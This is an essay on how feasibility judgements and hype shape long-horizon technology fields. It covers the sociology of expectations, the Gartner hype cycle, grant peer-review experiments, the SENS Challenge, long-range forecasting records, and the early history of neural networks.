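# How feasibility judgements and hype shape communities pursuing long-horizon technologies

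## What a feasibility judgement is, and what hype does to a research field

A long-horizon technology is one that its advocates expect to need a decade or more of work before anyone can show that it works as promised. Fusion power is the standard example, and large quantum computers are another. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, was also one for most of its history. People who join or fund such a field have to decide long before anyone can show that the technology works, so they rely on a feasibility judgement, which is a judgement that the technology can or cannot be built.

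Before a technology exists, shared beliefs about what it will do guide where people put their work and money. Sociologists call these beliefs expectations. Hype means public claims and excitement that go beyond the evidence. The two are hard to tell apart at the time, because nobody yet has the evidence that would distinguish them.

### Four questions in one word

Someone who asks whether a technology is feasible may want to know whether physics allows it, whether anybody knows a route to it, whether anyone can afford it, or when it will arrive. Each question needs different evidence. A calculation or a working example in nature can settle whether something is physically possible. Birds, for example, showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone could build an aeroplane. A known route is a series of steps from what laboratories can do now to the finished technology,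 with some experimental support for each step. Affordability depends on the estimated cost and on whether somebody is willing to pay it, so it is partly a political matter. The date depends on all of these, and most of all on money, so a researcher who says "twenty years" is often assuming a level of funding that nobody has offered.

People can give different answers about whether a technology is feasible without contradicting each other, because they may be judging different things. For example, a space elevator is a proposed cable that would run from the equator to beyond geostationary orbit, with vehicles climbing along it. A materials scientist may call it feasible because she has calculated that flawless carbon nanotubes could bear the load. An engineer may call it infeasible because nobody can make such a cable at anything near the required length. A treasury official may also call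 it infeasible because of the budget, and a forecaster may say it won't happen this century. A journalist could mistake these answers for a disagreement among experts.

People do sometimes dispute whether a technology is possible at all, as with molecular manufacturing, the proposal to build objects with machines that position individual molecules. But disputes that sound like this are often about how the technology could be built, what it would cost or when it would arrive. If physics forbids a technology, the discussion is over, but knowing that physics allows it leaves nearly everything else open. An advocate can therefore say truthfully that a technology is possible, and an audience can mistake this for a forecast that it will be built.

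### The arithmetic of five stages

Suppose a project has five stages, all of which must succeed. If each stage has an 80% chance of success once the stages before it have succeeded, the whole project has a 33% chance (0.8⁵). If each stage has a 60% chance, the project's chance is 8%.

| Chance of each stage | Chance of all five | Payoff needed to break even, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 1.7 |
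| 80% | 33% | 3.1 |
| 70% | 17% | 5.9 |
| 60% | 8% | 12.9 |
| 50% | 3% | 32 |

The last column assumes a funder who cares only about the average return and so pays whenever the chance of success times the payoff exceeds the cost. If a technology would be worth ten times its cost, this funder would support it after estimating an 80% chance of success at each stage, but not after estimating 60%. Neither estimate is extreme, and a difference in mood between two engineers could produce a gap of about twenty points. Multiplied across the stages, that gap becomes a fourfold difference in the overall chance of success.

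A project with an 8% chance of success can still be worth funding. If the technology would be worth a hundred times what it costs, each pound spent returns almost eight on average. But the funder has to be able to absorb losses, because thirteen unrelated projects with these odds would produce one success on average, with roughly a one-in-three chance of none. Stopping at the first failure makes the losses much smaller. If the five stages cost the same and each has a 60% chance of success, the average spend is only 46% of the full budget, and the break-even payoff falls from about thirteen times the full cost to about six. This is the financial case for milestones, which are results defined in advance that would show progress towards the goal, but it holds only if somebody stops the money when a milestone fails.

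This calculation is crude, and sceptics can abuse it as easily as enthusiasts can. A sceptic can push the answer towards zero by splitting a project into ten stages instead of five and ignoring that researchers often find ways around obstacles. Multiplying separate guesses for each stage also gives too low a figure if the stages tend to succeed or fail together. On the other hand, a list of stages drawn up in advance omits problems nobody has thought of, which can make the figure too high. The payoff is also a guess, and it is probably the easiest number to inflate, because advocates usually supply it and doubling it makes up for halving the odds.

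### How a promise turns into an obligation

Sociologists of expectations study what such claims do to the people who make and hear them. One of the field's founding ideas is the promise-requirement cycle, which the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described in 1993. A group of chemists might announce a new kind of battery, at first promising only cheap storage for everyone. Those who take an interest turn this general promise into specific demands. A carmaker wants a certain weight, a ministry wants a price by a certain year, and a regulator wants a fire test. Having taken the money, the chemists have to meet these requirements, and their backers judge progress against them. When results fall short, the group can ask for more time, lower the promise, or quietly redefine the target by changing what the milestone means. The cycle then starts again with the adjusted promise. Backers often tolerate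 a gap between promise and performance for some years, and each partial success makes them more patient.

The cycle changes what a field studies, because work that bears on a requirement finds support, while researchers with other questions have to look for money elsewhere. It also tempts researchers in neighbouring fields into relabelling, which means describing existing work in the terms of a newly fashionable field to share its money or standing.

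Shared expectations also help strangers coordinate. The student choosing a doctorate, the firm deciding whether to build test equipment and the official drafting a programme may never meet, but if all three expect the battery to arrive, their choices fit together. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, review research that describes collective expectations as a common reference point for very different groups. They also report an explanation for why expectations matter so much in the early phases, which is that there are few instruments or indicators of how well a technology performs, so people base their decisions on how well they expect it to perform.

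Expectations can also help to make themselves true. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of how AI companies write about AGI, summarises how promising a technology brings in investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. Moore's law is the familiar example. In 1965 the chip engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, which he later revised to every two years. From the 1990s the industry wrote the expected pace into shared roadmaps. Lens makers, chemical suppliers and chip designers then aimed at the same dates, each afraid of being late. The forecast held for decades partly because so many firms worked to meet it.

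The four senses of feasibility show how far a promise can fulfil itself. Belief in a technology can bring in money, which can bring a date forward or pay for the search for a route, but it can't change what physics allows. A promise can therefore fulfil itself only if the technology was possible all along, and the people making the promise may not know whether it was.

Vague promises have an advantage in recruiting, though they are harder to check than specific ones. *Making Sense of Quantum Technology* (2026), an interview study of how non-experts in that field talk about it, points out that describing a highly specific use can exclude groups who might have been interested, while a broad description appeals to a large audience. It warns that unspecific claims may feed further hype.

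### Who doubts, and who belongs

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that uncertainty about a technology first falls and then rises with distance from the people producing knowledge about it. The engineers who produced the missile accuracy figures knew what assumptions had gone into them, and had doubts. People who were committed to the programme but only used the figures had the fewest doubts. Doubt was higher again among people who were hostile to the programme or attached to a rival one. MacKenzie drew this pattern as a curve and named the dip in the middle the certainty trough.

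The curve is a sketch based on one field, and people close to a technology can become attached to it as well as doubtful about it. Still, it gives a useful warning about whom to ask. The people who decide on large budgets, such as programme managers, officials, executives and scientists in neighbouring disciplines, tend to be in the trough. They have heard the result but not the caveats. The builders could supply the caveats, but they are also applying for the grant, and may leave out of the application a doubt they voice in the laboratory. Doubt from people far outside the field is a poor guide by itself, since it may come more from hostility than from knowledge.

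Fields also decide whose judgement counts. In 1983 the American sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary work" for what scientists do to mark some people or ideas as outside legitimate science. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist and popular lecturer who changed his description of science to suit the rival he was comparing it with. Tyndall presented science as practical and useful when he compared it with religion, but as a pure pursuit of knowledge that needed no practical justification when he compared it with engineering.

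Hype gives a field reasons both to widen and to narrow its border. While money is flowing, the field benefits from letting in anyone who brings more of it, and nobody challenges people who relabel their work to fit. When an enthusiast's claims begin to embarrass the others, they have a reason to declare that the enthusiast is not a scientist. Some exclusion is necessary, because no field can answer every crank at length. But exclusion by itself is not evidence about whether the excluded idea would work. Refuting the idea takes a calculation or an experiment, which is more work than excluding the person who proposed it.

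### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known account of how enthusiasm for a technology rises and falls is the hype cycle, which Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the advisory firm Gartner, first drew in 1995. An "Innovation Trigger" gets people talking. Attention climbs to a "Peak of Inflated Expectations", drops into a "Trough of Disillusionment" as early users report poor results, then recovers along a "Slope of Enlightenment" to a "Plateau of Productivity". *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) explains this shape as the sum of a bell-shaped curve for early expectations and an S-shaped curve for the technology's maturity.

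Gartner (2003) told clients that most technologies were bound to follow this pattern, and Gartner now describes each chart as "an objective map". The firm produces more than 100 charts a year, according to CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*. Its analysts decide where a technology sits by looking at stock market activity, media citations and enquiries from clients, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. They place each technology on a curve whose shape is already fixed, so the charts are hard to use as evidence for that curve. An analyst can mark a technology as likely to become obsolete before it reaches the plateau, but the mark still sits on the same curve, which has no place for a technology that rises steadily without a peak and a slump.

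Independent studies support the hype-cycle curve much less than its popularity suggests. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compared internet telephony, gene therapy (treating disease by altering a patient's genes) and high-temperature superconductivity (materials that carry current without resistance at less extreme cold than older ones need). They concluded that hype patterns "indeed vary a lot", and that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact. Hopes for a single project swing quickly, while hopes for a whole field are steadier, so a field may outlive a failed project if people still believe in its general promise. Three cases are too few to show how common any pattern is, but they are enough to show that no single pattern fits every technology.

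In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found "incongruences". They suggested keeping the notion of hype, but not necessarily the cycle, and looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies mature. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reread Gartner's first hype cycle chart, from 1995. Object-oriented programming had since become so ordinary that nobody noticed it, "emergent computing" had vanished from public view, and speech recognition, which had looked almost finished, had needed decades more.

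There is also evidence for the hype cycle. Shi and Herniman describe a study of Dutch biofuels between 2000 and 2008, in which Alkemade and Suurs analysed several thousand public statements of expectation and saw signs of hype-cycle dynamics in all three fuel technologies they followed. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) makes a stronger claim, citing a study of 151 technologies as showing that most pass through all five stages. That study, *Picking the ICT technology winners* by Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen (2020), calculated rankings and other indices from Gartner's charts for 2008 to 2017. Gartner's analysts had already assumed the curve when they placed technologies on those charts, so the study is weak evidence that most technologies follow it.

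One problem is that researchers disagree about what the vertical axis measures. Gartner has sometimes labelled it visibility and sometimes expectations, and academics have used patents, press coverage and web searches as proxies. A technology can peak on one measure and not on another. *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 simulation study, describes the evidence as mixed and models what could produce the shape. In its model, expectations respond to performance, the media amplify them, and adoption funds further improvement. Expectations for the simulated technology overshoot, fall and recover, and how far they fall depends heavily on how strongly the media react and how slowly expectations adjust. The recovery comes as capability improves, so the model gives no reason to expect one where capability has stalled.

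The full curve comforts people in the trough because it shows a plateau ahead. Gartner itself concedes in *Understanding the Hype Cycle* that some technologies never leave the trough. CIO Wiki adds that "long-fuse" technologies may go through several peaks and troughs, which describes long-horizon fields rather well but also makes the model very hard to refute. It is safe to conclude that inflated hopes followed by disappointment are common, but an observer cannot tell from disappointment alone whether a recovery will follow.

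### Does a field need hype?

Neil Pollock and Robin Williams, who study innovation at the University of Edinburgh, think that asking whether hype is true or false misses much of what it does. In *After Hype* (2026), they argue that hype has become an organised business, with specialists who coach companies in making promises and analysts who grade the results. Their chapter *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* describes how Fenn's hype cycle chart began as a warning to buyers and became a guide to timing investments, with the trough presented as a possible moment to buy. If enough firms act on that advice, the chart helps to cause the recoveries it depicts. Their fieldwork, though, covers digital products, whose buyers find out within a few years whether the software works, and they accept that the extent of the shift has yet to be shown. Analysts have much less evidence to judge by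 in a field with a thirty-year horizon.

Defenders of hype argue that a radical technology needs funding before anyone can prove its worth, because people must first build it, improve it and find users for it. In a related argument from 1967, the economist Albert Hirschman said that people who underestimate the difficulties of development projects begin work they would otherwise refuse, and then find solutions because they are already committed. Some historians give the dotcom boom of the late 1990s similar credit, since investors who lost their money had paid for networks and platforms that later firms used. Such arguments are weakened by survivor bias, because fewer people remain to describe the projects that overconfidence ruined.

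Critics say that hype draws money and attention away from other work. In the 1980s, industrial robots dominated public discussion of automation, while programmable logic controllers, which run factory machinery, arguably did more and attracted little notice. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) holds that hype always benefits some people and harms others, and that the power to create it is unevenly spread. For example, Pollock and Williams note that North American firms, which have a well-developed trade in managing hype around them, often dominate the analysts' rankings, while European firms have more trouble getting recognition. Hype can also damage trust. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, call promises "crucial" to the momentum of many scientific ventures, but also note that failed expectations have in some cases severely damaged the credibility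 of professions and institutions. When a field is discredited, careful researchers lose funding along with those who made the promises.

Both sides have a point. Uncertain work does need people to act before the evidence is in, as hype's defenders argue, but that does not require anyone to exaggerate. A funder who understands the five-stage calculation can knowingly back a project with an 8% chance of success if the payoff is large enough, without being told that the chance is 33%. But applicants compete for funding. An applicant who writes 8% will lose the grant to one who writes 33% unless the reviewers can tell which of them is being honest, and researchers have begun to test by experiment whether reviewers can. Each applicant then has a reason to inflate their estimates, including those who would prefer that nobody did.

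## How well reviewers, panels and forecasters judge ambitious projects

Inflating a project's chances helps an applicant only if reviewers fail to notice. A proposal's true quality is hard to establish even after the work is done, so researchers have tested reviewers indirectly. They have varied who reads a proposal, or what the reader knows about other people's opinions, and measured how much the scores change. If the scores change a lot for these reasons, they are a poor guide to the proposal.

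### What moves a reviewer's score

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school. The school had asked for ideas about endocrine-related disease and received 150 short, single-author proposals. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's faculty as reviewers. Some had published on the disease, and others had no connection with it. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact, without knowing who had written them or who else was reading them. Differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in the resulting 2,130 scores.

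Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. Boudreau and colleagues measured closeness by comparing the subject keywords of each proposal with those of each reviewer's publications. The most distant reviewers scored proposals about one point higher than the closest ones did. Reviewers were assigned at random, so the gap can't be due to distant reviewers getting better proposals. Rivalry is also an unlikely explanation, because the effect grew steadily with closeness instead of jumping among the nearest competitors. The researchers think specialists see more problems. This fits the inner part of MacKenzie's certainty trough, where the people nearest the technical work have more doubts than those slightly further from it.

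The experiment had no independent measure of which ideas were good, so it cannot show whether the harsher scores were more accurate. But the choice of reviewer did affect the rankings. When Boudreau and colleagues re-ranked the 150 proposals using only the closest experts' scores, the average proposal moved by about 32 places.

Boudreau and colleagues also found a penalty for novelty, measured as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Among the 689 scores for which they had enough background data, the expected score was about 2.7 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel. A little novelty helped, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. This is weaker causal evidence than the result on expertise, because an experimenter can randomly assign reviewers but not novelty. They controlled for the applicants'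 publication records, the proposals' topics and several other factors, but they accept that very novel ideas may actually be worse on average.

Journal peer review can favour novel work. *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (2022), by Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues, examined about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals. Editors accepted the most novel fifth more often than the least novel fifth, by 6.5 percentage points. This result is not strictly comparable with the one for grant review, because the measures of novelty differ. A plausible reason for the contrast is that journal reviewers can see whether an unusual idea worked, while grant reviewers have to guess whether it will.

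Grant reviewers often discuss proposals before a decision. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) tested how seeing other scores affects reviewers, using two medical grant competitions with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, reviewers saw made-up scores attributed to "other reviewers" and could revise their own. Those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.73 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.46. In the second competition's written explanations, reviewers who had seen lower scores wrote more about the proposal and its weaknesses, while those who had seen similar or higher scores were more likely to write that they stood by their judgement.

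The asymmetry is less certain than those two averages suggest. Reviewers who had given top marks could only see lower scores, and those who had given bottom marks could only see higher ones, so the averages partly compare different kinds of reviewer. Among middling scores, which could go either way, Lane and colleagues found shifts of 0.63 down and 0.56 up in their simplest comparison, a gap about the size of the standard error on either figure. The gap widened again when they compared each reviewer with himself or herself. Reviewers may also have a good reason to take criticism more seriously than praise, since a low score may mean someone has spotted a fatal flaw.

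Funders usually average reviewers' scores, which puts bold proposals at a disadvantage even before the reviewers confer. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. Suppose three reviewers give a bold proposal 9, 8 and 3, and a safe one 7, 7 and 7. The safe one wins with an average of 7 to the bold one's 6.7. If the reviewers then see each other's scores and shift by Lane and colleagues' overall averages, the safe proposal stays at 7 and the bold one drops to 6.3, because each of its two supporters moves further than its critic.

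Reviewers' scores have some predictive value. In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Grants with a score one standard deviation worse received about 15% fewer citations, even after allowing for the applicants' records. Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalysed the better-scoring grants in 2016 and found that scores predicted productivity poorly among them. Reviewers may therefore be able to tell strong applications from weak ones without being able to rank the strong ones. This is a problem for the NIH, which has to rank strong applications because it funds fewer than one in six of all applications, according to Boudreau and colleagues. Neither analysis could include rejected applications, so we can't tell from them how many good projects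 reviewers turned down.

### Promotional words in applications

Grant applicants have been using increasingly promotional language for decades. Neil Millar, Bojan Batalo and Brian Budgell (2022) counted 139 promotional adjectives, such as "novel" and "innovative", in 901,717 abstracts of successful NIH applications from 1985 to 2020, and found that 130 became more common. This fits the idea that competition pushes applicants to exaggerate, but the study didn't include unsuccessful applications, so it can't show that the adjectives helped. The increase may also reflect a broader shift towards promotional language in scientific writing.

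In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, Hao Peng and colleagues (2024) analysed the full text of tens of thousands of funded and unfunded applications to the NIH, the US National Science Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. Applications with a higher percentage of promotional words were up to twice as likely to be funded. But promotional language was also associated with more innovative proposals and more citations later, so some of the enthusiasm was probably deserved.

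Hype does little to help reviewers find strong ideas, because any applicant can use strong words. Once applicants learn that "novel" helps, people with ordinary projects can use it too, and the word becomes less informative each year. An applicant who leaves it out then looks unambitious.

### Patient grants and managers with discretion

One alternative is to pick people instead of projects and leave them alone for longer. In the 1990s the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, appointed investigators for renewable five-year terms (now seven years) and let them change direction. A standard NIH grant supports a defined project, usually for three to five years. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) describe the institute as tolerating early failure and rewarding long-term success. They compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and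 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH money. They estimate that the appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and nearly doubled the number that reached the top 1% for citations. The Hughes investigators also published more papers that fared worse than anything they had written before, as one would expect from people taking larger risks.

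However, the institute did not choose its investigators at random, so Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier careers resembled those of the Hughes investigators. They then compared how each group's output changed. The weighting adjusts for differences that show up in a publication record, but not for anything the selectors learned from reading nominations and meeting candidates, such as that a candidate was about to make a breakthrough. Hughes investigators also received prestige and generous funding along with their freedom, so even if the whole package worked, the comparison can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure.

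Another approach gives one person the power to overrule reviewers. At ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, programme directors read the outside reviews but need not follow them. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied the agency's internal records in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2018) and found that directors preferred proposals on which the reviewers disagreed, especially where at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. Such a director might well have funded the proposal that scored 9, 8 and 3. It is still unclear whether discretion picks better projects or just bolder ones, because the records can't show how the rejected proposals would have turned out, and ARPA-E did not assign some proposals to directors and others to a strict average for comparison.

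ARPA-E copied its structure from DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. George Heilmeier, DARPA's director in the mid-1970s, wrote a list of questions for anyone proposing a programme. He asked them to explain, without jargon, what they were trying to do. He also asked how it is done today and what limits current practice, what is new in their approach and why it should succeed, and who cares and what difference success would make. Finally, he asked about the risks, cost and timescale, and what midterm and final "exams" would show whether the programme had worked.

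The Heilmeier questions separate several meanings of "feasible". An applicant has to describe an approach, estimate its cost, give a completion date and define in advance the milestones, or "exams", that will show whether the project is succeeding. The questions' high reputation owes a lot to DARPA's successes, but those projects also had large budgets and able managers, so the reputation is not good evidence that the questions improve choices. An applicant can also answer them by listing the risks without giving a probability of success. The exams are probably the most useful part, and DARPA now sets similar tests for companies that claim they can build a useful quantum computer.

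### The SENS Challenge

Reviewers have the least evidence to judge a plan when nobody has tried any part of it. Aubrey de Grey, a computer scientist by training who worked in genetics at the University of Cambridge, proposed one such plan, called Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS). He argued that ageing is damage that engineers could learn to repair. SENS listed seven kinds of damage and proposed a way to counter each. According to Live Science, the plan aimed at lifespans of a thousand years.

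*Technology Review*, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), profiled de Grey in 2005, and its editor, Jason Pontin, then looked for a specialist in ageing to answer him. Biologists criticised SENS to Pontin in private, but none would do so in public. Fight Aging!'s *Technology Review Announces SENS Challenge* quotes the announcement in which Pontin suggested that either SENS was too silly to deserve a busy scientist's time, or the specialists were rejecting it without looking at the details. He hoped a prize would show which explanation was right.

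The magazine and the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had co-founded, each put up half of the $20,000 prize. Entrants had to be molecular biologists with a record of publication on the biology of ageing, according to Bionity's *De Grey Technology Review controversy*. To win, they had to convince independent judges that SENS was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate".

The five judges were Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory; Anita Goel, founder of the company Nanobiosym; Vikram Kumar, a pathologist who ran the company Dimagi; Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer; and Craig Venter, a pioneer of genome sequencing. None was a specialist in ageing. Three of the five submissions they received met the terms. These came from Preston Estep and colleagues, from Charles Mobbs, and from Bret Weinstein, then a doctoral student.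 De Grey wrote a rebuttal to each, and the challengers replied.

In July 2006 the judges decided that nobody had won. *Is Defeating Aging Only a Dream?* (Crabsallover, 2010) reproduces their reasoning. Myhrvold, writing for the panel, placed SENS in "a middle ground of yet-to-be-tested ideas". He would be surprised if most of de Grey's claims proved correct, but he thought Estep's team had called SENS pseudoscience without being able to demonstrate it. Brooks complained that the team did not understand engineering. Venter wrote that the critics had not shown SENS to be unworthy of discussion, but that its proponents had not made a compelling case for it.

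The magazine still paid Estep's team its own $10,000, for careful scholarship, and the team gave the money to the American Federation for Aging Research. The Methuselah Foundation paid nothing, and its director, David Gobel, told Live Science the payment was "a perversion of the competition". De Grey treated the result as a vindication. He suggested in Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on the SENS Challenge Result* that colleagues had been unwise to criticise SENS so outspokenly.

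In *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, Estep (2006) objected that the judges lacked the relevant expertise. He explained that his team had never tried to prove SENS wrong, which is extremely difficult when a plan is untested and mixes real science with speculation. The team had instead looked for signs of pseudoscience, such as misrepresented evidence, and gave an example that anyone could check. De Grey had cited a study of mice as suggesting that certain changes in gene activity slow with age. Estep replied that in the normal mice, which supplied most of the data, the graphs showed a rise at every age. The judges' summary did not mention the dispute.

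Both sides had a point, because the outcome depended heavily on where the magazine had put the burden of proof. There were almost no experiments to go on, so whichever side had to prove its case was going to lose. Venter's comment suggests that de Grey would also have lost if the prize had been for showing that SENS deserved large-scale funding. The verdict was a fair answer to the question the magazine set, but it is almost no evidence that SENS would work. It is also weak evidence of what specialists thought, since the judges came from outside the field, and in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment reviewers were more generous simply because a proposal was further from their own expertise. A panel of specialists might not have been impartial either, because some of them had already denounced de Grey in print.

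The panel could have ruled on narrower questions, such as which repair was nearest to a test in mice, what result would count as failure and what the test would cost. Stopping ageing altogether would need all seven repairs, and if each had a 60% chance of working, the chance of all seven working would be about 3%. But each repair could be useful alone and could be studied in its own experiments. A US National Research Council committee faced much the same difficulty that year, when it had to report on molecular manufacturing.

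By 2025 at least some researchers were debating SENS in academic journals. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* treats it as one of two prominent frameworks for understanding ageing as several connected processes. To that extent the judges were right to leave the discussion open, although de Grey's proposed repairs still need their own experimental support.

### What is known about long-range forecasts

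Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from past exercises, even though people have published such forecasts for generations.

Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate they would be. Even precise forecasts require a judgement about how close is close enough. A 1972 forecast, for example, put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, so nobody can tell whether a person who was right half the time was overconfident or suitably modest.

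Forecasters may also score well only because the questions were easy. Muehlhauser wanted to compare forecasts with a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend in a straight line, but this is seldom possible with past exercises. Few forecasters had much reason to try hard, because as far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies ever went back to check the forecasts. He commissioned a new retrospective study to avoid some of these problems, but found its results hard to learn from too.

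Researchers have scored a few collections of technology forecasts. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002) had a panel of experts assess the list, and they judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be both good and on time, though the figure was about 80% for computing and communications. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) scored forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and rated their accuracy as quite high overall, again with a large difference between information technology and technologies meant to have physical effects. Muehlhauser lists both studies among those with the problems he describes.

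Computing had a long, steady trend to extrapolate, and an industry organised around sustaining it. Fusion reactors and molecular machines have had nothing comparable, so a forecaster's good record on computers is little reason to trust their date for either.

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems … fine*, reported on a project that scored predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Roughly half of Asimov's and Clarke's checkable predictions had come true, and a smaller share of Heinlein's. In the same year, the programmer Dan Luu scored a different set of well-known futurists and found that most of their predictions had failed. The results evidently depend a good deal on which futurists are scored and how generously.

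The most careful test of long-range forecasting concerns politics rather than technology. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for the probabilities that certain events would happen within 5, 10 or 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can help over decades on some subjects, but nobody has yet shown in advance which technologies are among them.

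### How long a field takes to stand on its own

A funder may also want to know how long a new field usually needs support. In *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, Snodin and Kinniment give dates for ten fields that set out to build a technology. They call a field established once it can attract money and people without relying on a particular small group.

| Field | Established | Event that marked it |
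|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Several countries admitted to having reactor programmes |
| Artificial intelligence | 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop brought the researchers together |
| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | Researchers built fully solid lithium batteries |
| Quantum computing | 1996 | The US government announced its interest |
| Genetic circuits | 2000 | Two papers in *Nature* demonstrated designed circuits |
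| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | US nanotechnology funding began and several groups were at work |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | Researchers found a way to avoid severe inflammation |
| Cultured meat | 2013 | A prototype burger had a public tasting |
| Molecular manufacturing | Not established | |
| SENS | Not established | |

The eight established fields took a median of 18 years from the first deliberate work to establishment. Genetic circuits took 5 years and cultured meat took 63. The other two fields were still not established after 31 and 40 years when Snodin wrote up the project. Leaving them out understates the typical time, and including them as not yet established raises the median to somewhere between 19 and 26 years.

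Most fields acquired risk-tolerant funding and an early prototype in the two decades before they became established. They did not seem to need a famous advocate, international competition or wide public awareness. Both unestablished fields lacked a prototype and faced opposition from mainstream scientists. *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) traces the origins of more than 350 fields and also emphasises new methods and tools rather than publicity. DNA nanotechnology fits that account. According to Snodin and Kinniment, one chemist, Ned Seeman, worked on it for 20 years until the tools were good enough to produce results that drew in other groups.

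Ten fields are a small and unrepresentative sample. Snodin points out that he and Kinniment probably knew of the two unestablished fields through futurist circles, where very ambitious ideas with hostile critics are common. They usually spent only 10 to 20 hours on each field, and the same person chose a field's establishment date and recorded the factors meant to explain it.

A field can also be established without a working technology. RNA vaccines reached the public about 15 years after their date in the table. Fusion researchers have had secure support since the 1950s but have yet to run a commercial power station. In 1951, a false report of controlled fusion helped start the race that established their field.

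## Neural networks: written off around 1970, dominant after 2012

A neural network is a computing system in which many simple units pass signals to one another through connections of adjustable strength. Engineers show it examples, and a training procedure adjusts these strengths, called weights, until the outputs are mostly right. Most of what people now call AI runs on neural networks, but for much of the time between the late 1960s and 2012, most AI researchers expected little from them. They favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers instead represent knowledge as symbols and write explicit rules for manipulating them.

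### The perceptron and its publicity

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research (ONR) presented the perceptron project to reporters in Washington. The perceptron's inventor was Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. Nobody had built the machine yet, so Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM computer. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reports that the simulation received 100 squares, placed at random on the left or right of a field, and gave the correct side for 97. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

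The perceptron compared images by how much they overlapped on its grid of sensors. This let it tell left from right, but would not have let it tell squares from triangles of the same size if either shape could appear on either side.

Rosenblatt later complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he had given them some encouragement. In his laboratory's magazine that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) announced the coming birth of a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". He was more careful in his technical writing, and his 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems. ONR, which funded him, benefited from the publicity too. Marshall Yovits, who ran the funding there, told Olazaran that a government agency needed press coverage to keep its public support.

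### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky of MIT had gone to school with Rosenblatt and had tried neural networks before turning to symbolic AI. In 1969 he and the mathematician Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a study of what such networks could and could not compute.

The simplest example of the difficulty involves one unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. With both weights at 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it computes AND, because the total exceeds 1.5 only when both inputs are 1. Rosenblatt had proved that if some set of weights solves a task, his training procedure will find such a set in a finite number of steps.

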